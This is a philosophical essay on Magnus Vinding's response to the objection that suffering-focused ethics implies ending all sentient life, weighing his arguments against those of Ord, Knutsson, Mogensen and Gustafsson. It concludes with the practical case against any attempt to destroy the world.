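# Magnus Vinding's reply to the objection that minimizing suffering means destroying the world

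## What is the world-destruction objection, and which views does it reach?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, whatever else they value. Magnus Vinding, a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues for such views in his book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) and then asks how best to act on them. He used to be a classical utilitarian, holding that the right act is the one that leads to the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. By his own account, he dismissed arguments for putting suffering first mainly because he avoided the subject and gave almost no thought to how bad suffering can get.

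The world-destruction objection is the charge that a view is implausible because it would make it right to kill everyone or end all sentient life. Critics have long raised it against views that aim to minimize suffering, arguing that the surest way to achieve that aim is to leave nobody alive who could suffer. It is the first objection Vinding answers in his eighth chapter.

The objection was first aimed at negative utilitarianism, a narrower view than suffering-focused ethics as a whole. In its strict form, negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. Happiness, knowledge and freedom matter on this view only insofar as they affect the amount of suffering. Vinding uses "suffering" to mean an overall bad state of feeling at a given moment, so a sore muscle during an enjoyable run does not count. Because nobody knows for certain what an act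 will lead to, utilitarians, negative or otherwise, can also judge acts by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### From Popper to Ord

The world-destruction objection draws on ideas that Karl Popper published in 1945 in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper denied that pain is simply negative pleasure, and he held that a suffering person has a claim on our help that a person already doing well does not. He proposed aiming for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He listed this demand with two others, that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny.

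The philosopher Simon Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* (2017), the fullest study of the debate, traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own view. Hedenius was a consequentialist, meaning that he judged acts by their outcomes. He gave weight to happiness as well as suffering, but he thought some evils were so bad that he could not see how any amount of good might outweigh them. The earliest known version of the objection was therefore aimed at a position quite close to Vinding's.

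The English version came three years later, in *Negative Utilitarianism* by the scholar of religion Ninian Smart (R. N. Smart, 1958). Smart gave the view its name and asked readers to imagine a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would reduce suffering, because everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying a natural death. Negative utilitarianism would therefore make it the ruler's duty to use the weapon, yet we would surely call the act wicked. Smart added that the killing need not be painless, since the toothache and illness ahead of a person usually outweigh the pain of a quick stab in the back.

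His brother, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, took up the argument. This brought it more notice, according to *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026), a reassessment that sides with the Smarts. One early defender, Harry Acton, protested in 1963 that reducing suffering is different from eliminating it. J. J. C. Smart replied that one might as well deny that zero is a number. His reply seems right against the strict view, because if less suffering is always better, none is best.

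Toby Ord brought the argument to a new audience in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). Some of his friends in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, called themselves negative utilitarians, and he wrote the essay to change their minds. He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because this would involve much less suffering than everyday life does.

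Put as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs like this:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering.
2. If sentient beings live on, some of them will suffer. If someone kills them all instantly and painlessly, none of them will.
3. So negative utilitarianism implies that anyone who can kill them all in this way ought to do it.
4. Killing them all would be wrong.
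5. So negative utilitarianism is mistaken, or at least much less plausible than it looked.

The argument is valid, so a defender has to dispute the factual claim about what killing everyone would lead to, dispute the judgment that it would be wrong, or hold a different view from the one the argument describes. Knutsson also points out that the argument objects to an act of killing, not only to giving suffering too much weight. For six decades it has helped to portray negative utilitarians as dangerous fanatics.

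### Two versions and four types of view

Knutsson separates two forms of the argument. In the first, which he calls Elimination, someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. In the second, Paradise with Suffering, the world has become a paradise, but some suffering would remain, possibly mild and brief, and someone can kill everyone there instantly and painlessly. In both cases, negative utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right.

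Elimination and Paradise with Suffering involve the same act, but it prevents very different suffering in each. Someone who defends the killing in Elimination can say that it prevents torture, starvation and animals being eaten alive. In Paradise with Suffering, it may prevent only a few stubbed toes. Paradise with Suffering is therefore the harsher test for a view on which any suffering can be decisive, but a much weaker test for a view that gives priority only to the worst suffering.

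Whether each version of the objection applies to a view depends on how that view weighs happiness. Ord distinguishes four types of negative utilitarianism. The table gives his definitions and what each type implies, assuming that Elimination takes place in the world as it is and that the suffering left in the paradise is mild.

| Type | How suffering and happiness count | Does it favor killing everyone in Elimination? | And in the paradise? |
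|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering counts | Yes | Yes |
| Lexical | Both count, but no amount of happiness outweighs any amount of suffering | Yes | Yes |
| Lexical threshold | Both count, but there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh | Yes, if the future holds suffering beyond the threshold | No |
| Weak | Both count, but suffering counts more | Only if suffering, with its extra weight, exceeds happiness | No, unless the extra weight is enormous |

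Ord observes that most people who want humanity to continue think its continuing has positive value, and he argues that a hardline negative utilitarian cannot say this. He is plainly right about the absolute type. A lexical negative utilitarian can say that human happiness is valuable, and even that its loss would be a pity, but that value can never decide the matter while any suffering is at stake, whereas on the weak type it can. A classical utilitarian can also say that humanity's continuing has positive value, though Knutsson argues that classical utilitarianism faces world-destruction arguments of its own.

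A lexical threshold is a level of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh, and Ord doubts that one could exist. His argument uses a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If every step makes things only finitely better, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. Anyone who keeps the threshold has to accept a sudden jump somewhere in the series. Knutsson (2016), replying to Ord's essay, compares the problem to baldness, since some people are bald and others are not, though no single hair makes the difference. If Ord is right, a believer in thresholds might well retreat to the weak type, and then Elimination would no longer be decisive either. It would depend on how much happiness the future holds.

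Vinding (2022) also disputes parts of Ord's historical account in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. Ord presents Popper's remark about suffering as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Vinding replies that the passage Ord quotes comes from a different note from the one containing the three principles, and that Popper called the fight against suffering a duty. Both agree that Popper was not a negative utilitarian. J. J. C. Smart (1989) agreed in *Negative utilitarianism*, remarking that if Popper had been one, he would have been "a singularly muddle headed one".

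Ord also wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported the view. Vinding responds with a list of counterexamples borrowed from Knutsson, including Clark Wolf, Thomas Metzinger, and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who described themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". The list refutes Ord's claim as written, since he counts the weak type as negative utilitarianism. It is weaker evidence of support for the strict form, which, as Knutsson allows, may be what philosophers have in mind when they dismiss the view. Arrhenius and Bykvist, though they place themselves in the family, endorse the world-destruction objection against one form of the view.

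### What Vinding defends

Vinding most wants his readers to accept the practical claim that reducing suffering deserves special priority in what we do. Someone can accept this and still value happiness, achievement or liberty for their own sake. Even a classical utilitarian can accept it, he says, especially one who thinks that suffering runs deeper than happiness and comes about more easily. Ord calls it "perfectly reasonable" for a classical utilitarian to believe that relieving suffering is, in many common cases, more effective than promoting happiness. The world-destruction objection can hardly refute a claim so compatible with Ord's own theory. However, the practical claim is compatible with so many views that it rules out rather little.

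Vinding goes further in his fourth and fifth chapters and defends two views about extreme suffering, which is suffering so intense that whoever endures it finds ending it more important than anything else. He notes that these views imply the practical claim but do not follow from it, so a reader may reject both views and still agree with the book's main recommendation.

The fourth chapter sets out what Vinding calls the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. It starts from the common-sense rule that if a person judges some pleasure to have been worth the pain, then it was. But suppose one person, in agony, judges that no good could ever make up for this, and another, in bliss, judges that the bliss would make up for any agony whatever. They cannot both be right, and the rule gives us no way to decide between them. Vinding answers that we should side with whoever is worst off. More exactly,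 he thinks we should minimize the moments of suffering that the sufferer finds unbearable, meaning they cannot consent to it however hard they try, and that the sufferer also thinks no positive good could outweigh.

One of Vinding's examples is Dax Cowart, a pilot who suffered severe burns over two thirds of his skin in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him against his will for fourteen months. He later earned a law degree, married and lived what he considered a happy life, but he still thought that dying would have been better than going through the treatment. Accepting Vinding's principle essentially means refusing to tell Cowart that he was wrong.

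In the fifth chapter Vinding argues for much the same priority as a moral realist, someone who thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. His premises are that suffering is bad in itself, in a way that gives us reason to prevent it, and that the badness of extreme suffering is of a different order from anything else. He concludes that the most important thing about any act is how far it minimizes extreme suffering. He admits that he can make these premises plausible but cannot prove them, because he thinks only the direct experience of suffering can confirm them.

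The elimination objection applies to both of these views. The world contains extreme suffering, a painless end to sentient life would stop it, and on these views no competing consideration is strong enough to outweigh that. Vinding openly accepts the related conclusion that, by the principle of sympathy, it would have been better if the world had never existed.

Vinding groups these two chapters with defenses of the lexical threshold type, and the aches in Paradise with Suffering fall short of any such threshold, so the aches alone don't expose his stronger views to the objection. But he also says that in practice we should reduce the greatest amount of unendurable suffering "in expectation", which means counting risks as well as certainties. If there were even a small chance that somebody in the paradise would one day burn to death, the expected amount of extreme suffering would be above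 zero, and killing everyone painlessly would bring it down to zero. His stronger views therefore escape this version of the objection only if the paradise is guaranteed to stay free of extreme suffering.

### The pluralist reply

Many people who put suffering first hold a pluralist view, a moral view with several basic principles, such as a duty to reduce suffering and a duty not to kill. Vinding draws on several such views to show that a strong focus on suffering need not lead to destroying the world.

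Jamie Mayerfeld is the clearest example of someone who gives very strong priority to reducing suffering but rejects destroying the world. He believes that no amount of bliss could justify allowing the lifelong torture of a single being, but he is also "sure that it is wrong to seek the destruction of sentient life", painlessly or otherwise. He says that the world may have been better if it had never come into existence, but that it doesn't follow that we may destroy the lives already here, because they belong to persons, whose autonomy and value we have to respect.

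Wolf (1997), in *Person-Affecting Utilitarianism and Population Policy*, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to competing duties. Wolf thinks our main obligation concerning welfare is to reduce suffering. This obligation is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless a weightier one defeats it, and he suggests that the obligation not to kill might do so. In an earlier paper he argued instead that policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living.

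Jonathan Leighton's version, which he calls "negative utilitarianism plus", is more openly pragmatic. He says we should do our best to reduce preventable suffering and "categorically refuse to intentionally destroy the planet". This refusal is a side-constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when it seems to promise a better outcome. Ord warns that some amendments of this sort have an independent justification, while others are epicycles, added only to save the theory. Mayerfeld's respect for persons clearly has an independent justification. Leighton's refusal, as Vinding reports it, looks more like an epicycle, though perhaps a sensible one.

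Alongside the pluralists, Vinding quotes Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism. Breyer writes that an oncologist who tries to rid her patients of cancer has not succeeded if they die, and that a Buddhist who annihilated the world would likewise not have cured it of suffering. But Breyer (2015), in *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology*, argues that for at least the Pāli Buddhist tradition the cessation of suffering is the only intrinsic good, which doesn't sound like pluralism. If the analogy worked, it would protect even a view with a single value. That is doubtful, because we call the oncologist a failure on the grounds that we wanted her patients to live. If we cared only about the amount of cancer in the world, we would say she had succeeded. To avoid the conclusion that the world should be destroyed, Breyer's Buddhist has to aim at living beings who are free of suffering,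 which is a different goal from the least possible suffering.

R. N. Smart anticipated the pluralist reply, since Popper had put two other principles alongside the one about suffering. Somebody who destroys the world is presumably a tyrant, however benevolent, and Popper opposed tyranny. Smart answered that we oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and destroying the world would leave no long run in which misery could occur. He added that even if the principles do stand side by side, they conflict in this case, and anyone who takes the reduction of suffering seriously should give it priority.

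Mayerfeld and Wolf can resist the objection because they take suffering very seriously but think the duty not to kill is stronger here. Nothing in Smart's two pages shows that they are confused. Even Tabatabaei, who thinks most defenders of negative utilitarianism have dodged the objection, ends by recommending that they add principles such as a right to life, so he disagrees with the pluralists about very little. The broad family of suffering-focused views survives because it includes views on which something besides suffering counts. This reply doesn't help someone who believes that only suffering counts, since they would have to give up that belief to use it.

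Vinding's two stronger views fall between these positions. On these views, extreme suffering matters most, but Vinding stresses that they leave open what else has value. When he weighs extreme suffering against individual liberty, he concludes that preventing extreme suffering comes first wherever the two conflict. A duty not to kill, added on the same terms, would also have to give way in exactly the case Smart described. Vinding therefore cannot use Mayerfeld's answer here, and he does not claim to. He grants that, in theory, it would be right to push a button that ended all sentient life if the alternative were to let it continue with the extreme suffering it entails.

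## Does the case of a button that ends all life refute these views?

Vinding limits this concession to his two stronger views, and to a choice between pressing the button and letting sentient life "keep existing with the extreme suffering it entails". He adds that a different button, one that let life go on without extreme suffering, could be better still. Both buttons would prevent all extreme suffering, so his views rank them equally on what matters most, and other values can decide between them. Someone who also values happiness or knowledge would choose the button that keeps life going, while a strict negative utilitarian would choose the button that ends life if the alternative left even mild suffering.

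Vinding also thinks that nobody should try to end life in practice, but this doesn't answer the theoretical objection, because a view can be implausible for what it implies about a case that will never arise. So he argues that the conclusion is less absurd than it sounds.

### Is the conclusion absurd?

Vinding begins with beings who are suffering so badly right now that ending their suffering matters more to them than anything else. He asks whether we can confidently call their judgment absurd, and whether we would still call it absurd to press the button if someone made us watch whoever is suffering most on the planet today. The question is fair, but the sufferers' judgment is about their own suffering. Dax Cowart thought that dying would have been better than going through his treatment, but this doesn't imply that everyone else should have died too. That conclusion requires something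 like Vinding's principle of sympathy for intense suffering, which is the view in dispute.

Vinding also warns that we have what the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls an "existence bias", an evolved tendency to favor continued existence under almost any circumstances. If evolution would have made us dread the end of life whether or not it was bad, our dread is poor evidence that it is bad. However, evolution also gave us our aversion to pain, which Vinding doesn't dismiss as a bias because he thinks our preference for avoiding negative states arguably reflects how bad they feel. Someone who wants to live can say much the same about their desire to live. The bias argument gives us some reason to distrust our feelings about an empty world, but less reason to doubt that killing people who want to live is wrong, since we also believe this about single murders, which don't threaten the survival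 of life.

Finally, Vinding asks whether we would press a button to create a world containing such suffering. If we would refuse, or seriously hesitate, he thinks we should also hesitate to dismiss as absurd the view that a painless end to sentient life would be better than its continuation. In a note he adds that he is not claiming that declining to create a world is morally equivalent to ending one, only that if the first is not obviously absurd, we should be slow to call the second absurd.

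Even this modest claim needs a link between the two judgments, and ordinary cases suggest that the link is weak. A couple may decide not to conceive a child who would probably have a painful illness. Their decision gives them no reason to be less sure that killing such a child, once born and wanting to live, would be wrong, because only a child who exists has a life to lose. Mayerfeld, whom Vinding quotes, thinks this difference between not creating and destroying may be crucial.

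Teo Ajantaival, who defends views on which nothing can make up for suffering, tries to remove the difference by asking us to imagine standing outside a world, unaffected by anything we choose. At a certain moment, either that world ends, or a world identical to its future begins where there would otherwise be nothing. If only the experiences that follow count, letting the old world continue is equivalent to creating the new one. This redescription removes our attachment to how things already are and our tendency to judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts.

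This should trouble classical utilitarians, who judge acts by the experiences they lead to and so cannot appeal to a basic difference between creating and destroying. For anyone else, the redescription leaves out the killing they object to. The test can also count against putting suffering first. Most people would surely create a paradise with a few stubbed toes in it, though Ajantaival would not. Many would create the actual world too. Ord presumably would, at least if only humans counted, because he believes that the average human life contains a significant amount of positive well-being. The test will mostly persuade people who already doubt that the world is worth its worst suffering.

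### Extinction without killing

The button may seem horrible partly because it kills and partly because it leaves the world empty. Vinding separates the two in his reply to *The weight of suffering* (2022), a paper by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Mogensen examines the view that some lives are so terrible that no number of good lives could make up for adding one of them. He thinks the view's "greatest cost" is that it seems to make extinction desirable.

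In *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding answers that it matters how extinction comes about. If everybody freely chose not to have children, humanity would end without murder, and probably with fewer deaths than if it had carried on. Violent extinction adds murder, violated rights and frustrated wishes. A person can accept the view Mogensen describes and still hold that these are about as bad as the worst lives.

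The distinction is good and weakens the assumption that an empty world must be a terrible outcome. But it does little to defend Vinding's concession that pressing the button would be right, because the button kills everyone. His stronger views also can't treat murder as comparable to extreme suffering, since they prioritize preventing extreme suffering over everything else. Mogensen points out that the view he examines only ranks populations as better or worse, and that we might have strong independent reasons to preserve humanity. Vinding's concession goes further because it is a claim about how to act.

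### Can enough happiness outweigh any suffering?

The concession rests on the idea that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Without it, a happy enough future would make pressing the button wrong even if the future also contained some torture. This is why Ord's continuity argument against lexical thresholds, mentioned earlier, matters so much here. In full, it goes like this:

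1. Line up pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with each one barely milder than the one before.
2. Suppose that a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million people at the next level down, and so on along the line. Then it is only finitely many times as bad as a million people each getting a pinprick.
3. A million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one, unless at some point a single extra pinprick makes things infinitely worse.
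4. Some amount of happiness can outweigh one pinprick. Ord suggests a happy year of life with no suffering in it.
5. So preventing the agony of a million people is only finitely many times as good as a happy year.
6. By adding happiness in small steps, we can reach an amount that is better than a happy year by any finite multiple. Some amount of happiness therefore outweighs the agony.

If, for example, there are 1,000 steps and each pain is 1% worse than the next one down, agony is about 21,000 times as bad as a pinprick, because 1.01 to the power of 1,000 is about 21,000. A million people in agony would then be as bad as about 21 billion pinpricks, and if a happy year makes up for one pinprick, more than about 21 billion happy years would outweigh them. The particular numbers don't matter, because multiplying finitely many finite numbers always gives a finite number.

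Ord argues that anyone who believes in thresholds must accept a strange jump somewhere. Either a barely stronger pain is infinitely worse, or one more pinprick is, or there is some tiny improvement that no amount of extra happiness could match. He finds all three very unintuitive, but concedes that they are "not quite so bad" as the problems facing views on which any suffering at all trumps happiness.

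In his point-by-point critique of Ord, Vinding objects that the argument assumes what it has to prove. It represents values as real numbers and adds them in the ordinary way, which already rules out thresholds. Someone who believes in thresholds can hold that one day of torture is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely worse".

This is a reasonable answer to Ord's version, but Vinding's book discusses another version that doesn't rely on numbers. For any period of suffering, slightly milder suffering seems worse if it lasts much longer. If we repeat this step enough times, we conclude that a vast stretch of mild suffering is worse than a short spell of extreme suffering. So if happiness can outweigh the mild suffering, it can outweigh the extreme suffering too. This argument requires only that if one thing is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third,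 the first is worse than the third.

Vinding offers several replies. In his fourth chapter, he defends at length a sharp threshold at the point where the sufferer can no longer consent to the suffering. That point at least matters to the sufferer, though a barely noticeable increase in pain might push someone past it. But he thinks a believer in thresholds can stay largely agnostic about the details. The threshold might instead be vague, as in Knutsson's comparison with baldness, where every small step seems plausible although the whole series is unsound.

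Another possibility is that each additional case of mild suffering adds less to the total. If the first headache counts for 1, the second for a half, the third for a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2, and a day of torture that counts for 5 is worse than any number of headaches. The drawback is that the hundredth person's headache hardly matters, simply because ninety-nine others have one.

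Vinding also rejects Ord's fourth step, doubting that happiness can outweigh even mild suffering, especially when the happiness goes to someone else. Rejecting the step would stop the argument, but it would also turn a threshold view into Ord's lexical type, which favors killing everyone in a paradise to prevent a stubbed toe. I think the better reply is to keep the threshold and accept that it is vague.

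He is also right that rejecting thresholds has a drawback. Without them, some number of mild pains would be worse than a full day of the most horrible torture. Mogensen turns this thought into an argument for thresholds. Suppose that adding good lives to a population always makes things worse if we also add enough lives that are barely not worth living. Suppose also that one tortured life is worse than any number of those barely bad lives. Then adding the good lives along with one tortured life must also make things worse, however many good lives there are. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, and his second supposition is already a threshold claim about suffering, so Ord could reject it. But many people find that supposition plausible, and philosophers who don't put suffering first also use thresholds. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel develops a threshold theory to avoid the conclusion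 that enough mediocre lives would be better than any number of excellent ones.

### Classical utilitarianism has buttons too

Ord recommends classical utilitarianism instead. Knutsson argues, in the paper that the journal *Inquiry* published in 2019, that this would be a poor reason to switch, because classical utilitarianism also implies that killing everyone would be right in some cases. He gives three:

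- **Traditional Utilitarian Elimination:** if sentient life continues, the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly.
- **Suboptimal Earth:** someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, and the total of happiness minus suffering will be slightly higher. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right.
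- **Suboptimal Paradise:** the world is a paradise with no suffering at all, but someone can kill its inhabitants and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Again, classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right.

Traditional Utilitarian Elimination may not be far-fetched once animals are counted. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, but beef cattle 6 and 2. For chickens raised for meat, one gave 3 and the other −8. Given such disagreement and the countless wild animals that die soon after birth, a classical utilitarian can hardly be sure that the world's total welfare is positive.

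The replacement cases matter more for the comparison, because there classical utilitarianism can require killing that negative utilitarianism forbids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the possible futures:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Kill everyone and replace nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

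If the choice is between the first two options, classical utilitarianism requires killing and replacing everyone, because 210 is more than 60. Negative utilitarianism forbids it, because 90 units of suffering is more than 40. If the third option is also available, negative utilitarianism requires it. On this view, the replacements' suffering counts against the second option, but killing is not wrong in itself. In Suboptimal Paradise, where nobody suffers, negative utilitarianism would even permit killing and replacing everyone, as long as the replacements didn't suffer either.

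Knutsson finds the implications of classical utilitarianism harder to accept. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots somebody who is about to murder others. Killing to bring happier beings into existence lacks that justification. This distinction seems right, but his examples differ from the button case. The animal dies for its own good and the attacker is a threat, whereas most of the button's victims pose no threat and would not judge themselves better off dead.

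His official, more cautious conclusion is that no available reply defends classical utilitarianism more convincingly than it defends negative utilitarianism, so elimination arguments give us no reason to prefer the classical theory. Vinding relies on this comparison and adds a more disturbing button, which would torture everyone in our world for years, destroy it, and then create a new world with enough pleasure to compensate. Classical utilitarianism would oblige us to press it. The philosopher David Pearce gives a smaller example in his pinprick argument, which BLTC Research hosts. If the world's pleasures and pains balanced exactly, one additional pinprick would apparently oblige a classical utilitarian to end the world.

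All this is awkward for Ord, but it can't show that pressing Vinding's button would be right. Someone who thinks that killing everyone is wrong in all of these cases can reject both theories, and the comparison gives them a second reason to do so. Knutsson says he is writing for people choosing among theories of this kind. He also points out that adding more values isn't always enough. A theory that included beauty and courage as well as well-being might still imply that a courageous person should replace everyone with happier beings in a more beautiful world. Pluralists avoid this implication only if their extra principle protects the people already alive.

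### A counterexample for negative utilitarianism alone

In *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that many familiar counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, so he looks for one that does not. His main case, Bliss versus Torture, involves no killing. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss and then feels a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture while everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, negative utilitarianism implies that the torture outcome is better once there are more than a trillion people. Yet the blissful outcome seems better for every person, including the one who would otherwise be tortured.

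Vinding responds in *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, another piece from the Center for Reducing Suffering. He first argues that the case doesn't apply to views like his, on which no number of pinpricks is as bad as a century of torture. Gustafsson grants this. Vinding also argues that classical utilitarianism faces a similar case. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. In the first, everyone spends a century feeling nothing good or bad. In the second, one person is tortured for a century while everyone else gets fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and then one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's torture, so classical utilitarianism prefers the second outcome.

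That result is horrible, and arguably worse than Gustafsson's, but it is less clear that everyone would oppose it. Vinding cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% said they would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. Many of the others might accept it for enough happy years, whereas hardly anyone would turn down a century of bliss to avoid a pinprick. Vinding replies that the size of the majority is an odd basis for a moral argument, and that the amount of torture matters more.

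Gustafsson's other case, which targets views with thresholds, is more serious for Vinding. In one outcome, everyone gets a century of bliss, but one person then briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone gets a century of pain just short of severe. On a lexical view that gives priority to avoiding severe pain, the second outcome is better, however many people there are.

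Vinding suggests that a defender of sharp thresholds could put the line between mild discomfort and genuine pain, so that the second outcome is only a century of discomfort. That makes the case easier to accept, but in his book he gives priority to suffering that the sufferer cannot bear, and just short of that lies a century of agony that people can barely endure. He also replies that the case doesn't apply to views with a vague threshold. But Gustafsson could move the two pains further apart, so that one is clearly unbearable and the other is terrible but clearly bearable. A defender could follow Mayerfeld, as Vinding allows, and give absolute priority only to extreme suffering that lasts for some minimum time. A single moment of unbearable pain would then not get that priority, but a somewhat longer spell of it for one person would still outweigh a century of barely bearable pain for everyone.

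## Why does Vinding say that trying to end life would be wrong in practice?

Vinding argues that a real attempt to end life would probably increase extreme suffering, so it would be wrong even on his stronger views. A real attempt would not have the guaranteed outcome of the button and centuries-of-bliss thought experiments, and somebody who wants to minimize extreme suffering would have to consider everything it might lead to, including failure. In a note, Vinding allows some probability that ending all life would turn out to be the best we could do. But he thinks this is true of every plausible view that judges acts by their outcomes, including classical utilitarianism, because on any of them the future might be bad enough to justify it.

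### What might replace humanity

Vinding's first reason is that nobody knows whether a future without humanity would contain less extreme suffering. If humans died out, another species on Earth might eventually build a civilization, or a civilization from another planet might spread into our region of space. Either could cause more suffering than we would have.

Knutsson lists considerations for and against the idea that extinction would reduce suffering, but doesn't try to decide which side is stronger. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of which suffer badly, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. On the other hand, extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth, and a new civilization might not have time to develop before the planet became uninhabitable.

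Vinding says this uncertainty is itself a strong reason against trying to end human civilization, but that inference seems hasty. For someone who judges acts by expected value, not knowing which future holds more suffering moves the expected benefit of extinction toward zero, but it doesn't make extinction harmful. Uncertainty does favor waiting, because survivors can learn more and nobody can reverse an extinction. Still, someone fairly confident that humanity would make things worse would need another reason not to act.

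### Why an attempt would probably backfire

Vinding addresses his next argument to that person. He thinks any attempt to end life would probably make the future less stable and less cooperative, and weaken people's compassion and concern for suffering. He quotes the anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*'s claim that a decent future is much closer in value to no future at all than to a future that goes badly wrong. If so, an attempt that made a terrible future slightly more likely could do more expected harm than good.

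Elsewhere in the book, Vinding gives a reason to expect that disrupting people's values would do more harm than good. Most people already agree that suffering is bad and worth preventing. He guesses that humanity's values are about 30 degrees away from the goal of reducing suffering, out of a possible 180, so they have much more room to get worse than to get better.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the future has a 1% chance of containing 10,000 units of extreme suffering and a 99% chance of containing 10. The expected amount is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 10, or 109.9 units. Suppose also that someone tries to end all life, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and that a failed attempt raises the chance of the worse future from 1% to 1.1%.

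| What happens (invented numbers) | Chance of the bad future | Expected units of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries | 1% | 109.9 |
| Someone tries and succeeds | 0% | 0 |
| Someone tries and fails | 1.1% | about 119.9 |

The attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing all 109.9 units of suffering, which reduces expected suffering by about 0.11 units. The far more likely failure adds about 10. Overall, the attempt raises expected suffering from 109.9 units to about 119.8, so it does roughly ninety times as much expected harm as good.

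This result depends mainly on two assumptions, that success is very unlikely and that failure makes the bad future more likely. The calculation would favor trying if a failed attempt had no effect on the future, or if the chance of success were above about 8%, even if failure backfired just as badly. But if the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, a failure that raised the chance of the bad future by just over a thousandth of a percentage point would cancel the gain. The example also assumes, in favor of trying, that success would leave no suffering anywhere. If another civilization took humanity's place, the gain would shrink or disappear.

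Making the worst case much larger barely changes the chance of success needed to break even. If the bad future held 10 million units of suffering instead of 10,000, that chance would rise only from about 8% to about 9%, because success would prevent the same catastrophe that failure makes more likely. So Vinding's argument needs the claim that failed attempts make the worst futures more likely, as well as the point that the future could contain a great deal of suffering. He supports this claim with general considerations about trust and conflict but doesn't estimate the effect. The claim is plausible, but nobody has measured how a failed attempt would change the distant future.

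### The appeal of getting to zero

Vinding suspects that a proportion bias makes ending all suffering look better than it is. People are more eager to help ten individuals out of twenty than ten out of a hundred. Ajantaival makes the same point and cites an experiment in which people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920. On reflection, most of them agreed that the larger number of lives saved should count for more.

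In the invented example, ending all the suffering in the milder future would reduce suffering by 10 units. Preventing just 1% of the suffering in the bad future would reduce it by 100, although 9,900 would remain. Lowering the chance of the bad future from 1% to 0.99% would reduce expected suffering by about one unit, which is about nine times as much as trying to end life could, even before counting the harm from failure.

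The bias could explain why somebody would focus on abolishing the suffering we see around us and forget the much larger amounts that might come later. But pointing out the bias doesn't answer someone who has those larger amounts in mind and believes that extinction is the way to prevent them. Vinding has to answer that person with the backfire argument and the claim that there is something better to do.

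### What cooperation gains

Vinding's tenth chapter argues that working with people who hold other values is better than trying to end life. He borrows an example of what Ord has called moral trade. A Republican and a Democrat each plan to give $1,000 to their own party, and the two gifts would largely cancel out. If they instead give the money to a charity they both like, each may prefer the result, because the charity gets $2,000 and the opposing party gets $1,000 less.

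Reducing suffering is unusually well suited to such cooperation because so many people already want it. Vinding cites a survey of more than 14,000 people by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. When asked what a future civilization should ideally aim for, respondents chose minimizing suffering more often than any other goal, including maximizing positive experiences. Nearly everyone can also support efforts to avoid the worst futures. Someone who tried to end life would be attacking the people whose help they most needed to reduce suffering.

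Vinding also draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who simulated repeated games in which players could cooperate or take advantage of each other. The winning strategy was to cooperate first, continue as long as the other player did, and retaliate otherwise. When Axelrod added random mistakes, a more forgiving version did better. It cooperated in about 10% of the cases where the original would have retaliated.

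These results support cooperation among people who will have to deal with each other again, so they don't obviously apply to an act that would leave nobody alive. The argument from cooperation therefore depends on the attempt being likely to fail. After a failed attempt, those who wanted to reduce suffering would still have to deal with other people many times, and nobody could trust them.

### A rule against trying

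Vinding thinks that even someone who cares only about minimizing suffering should probably adopt a side-constraint against trying to destroy the world, because the expected consequences of such attempts look so bad. Such a person would not recalculate whenever an opportunity seemed to arise. Vinding recommends the same rule to classical utilitarians.

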